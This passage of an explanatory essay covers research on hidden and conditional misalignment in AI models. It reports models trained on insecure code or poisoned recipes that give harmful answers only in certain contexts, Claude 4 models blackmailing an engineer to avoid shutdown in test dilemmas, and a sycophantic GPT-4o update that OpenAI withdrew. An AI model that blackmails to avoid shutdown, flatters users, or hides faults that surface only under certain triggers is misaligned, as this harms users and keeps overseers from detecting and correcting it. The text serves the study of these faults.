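But a low rate of harmful answers on a standard test can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The retrained models could pass the usual tests and still give harmful answers when a prompt asked for a reply formatted like code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless recipes and fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers when the user was bored on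 a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The good examples had confined the fault to certain contexts without removing it. An auditor who saw only the test results, and not the training data, would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

In invented workplace dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody had planted this fault, and Anthropic had to repair it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop this kind of behaviour. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

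| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

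The advice conversations were the least like the tests, yet they matched the best result with a small fraction of the data and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on that kind of audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

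The team found the cause by experimenting with training data, without examining the model's internals. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, and the fault appeared when the model could act through software tools. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and has used the new methods in every model since Opus 4.5, which it released that November.

AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and social bias, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. White-box tools were secondary.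 For sycophancy, the agents used steering to make a model write less flattering answers, then trained it on those answers.

These repairs may have had side effects. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the team's check, which could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The team didn't test whether the repairs persist after extensive further training.

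The agents need a test that measures the fault, so somebody must recognise the fault first. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that where results are hard to check, automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI corrected a fault in ChatGPT in less than a week. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about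 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI learned of the fault from the released model's behaviour. It mentions early usage, internal signals and user feedback, without saying which mattered most. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone found the fault by looking inside the model.

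Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but it scored well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

The likely cause was a badly chosen training target. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A trial that measured whether users liked the model was therefore unlikely to expose the fault. Similarly, an audit of the cost-based score would have found little wrong if it had used cost as its outcome.

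OpenAI already had a replacement when it recognised the fault, and it runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so a single decision changed the model for everyone. By contrast, laboratories had to adopt the new kidney equation one by one, and many organisations kept Epic's old sepsis model for years. Anthropic had as much control over its models as OpenAI did, but it needed months to work out a repair. Developers of open models can publish corrected weights but can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

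Central control also leaves one company to decide what counts as a fault, and OpenAI at first gave more weight to the users who liked the update than to the testers who doubted it. Flattery is unusually easy for users to notice, but a job applicant whom a model rejects because of their name sees only one decision, and the employer may see nothing odd in any single case. Someone would have to compare the model's decisions on many matched résumés to find the pattern, and until then the company would have no reason to replace the model.
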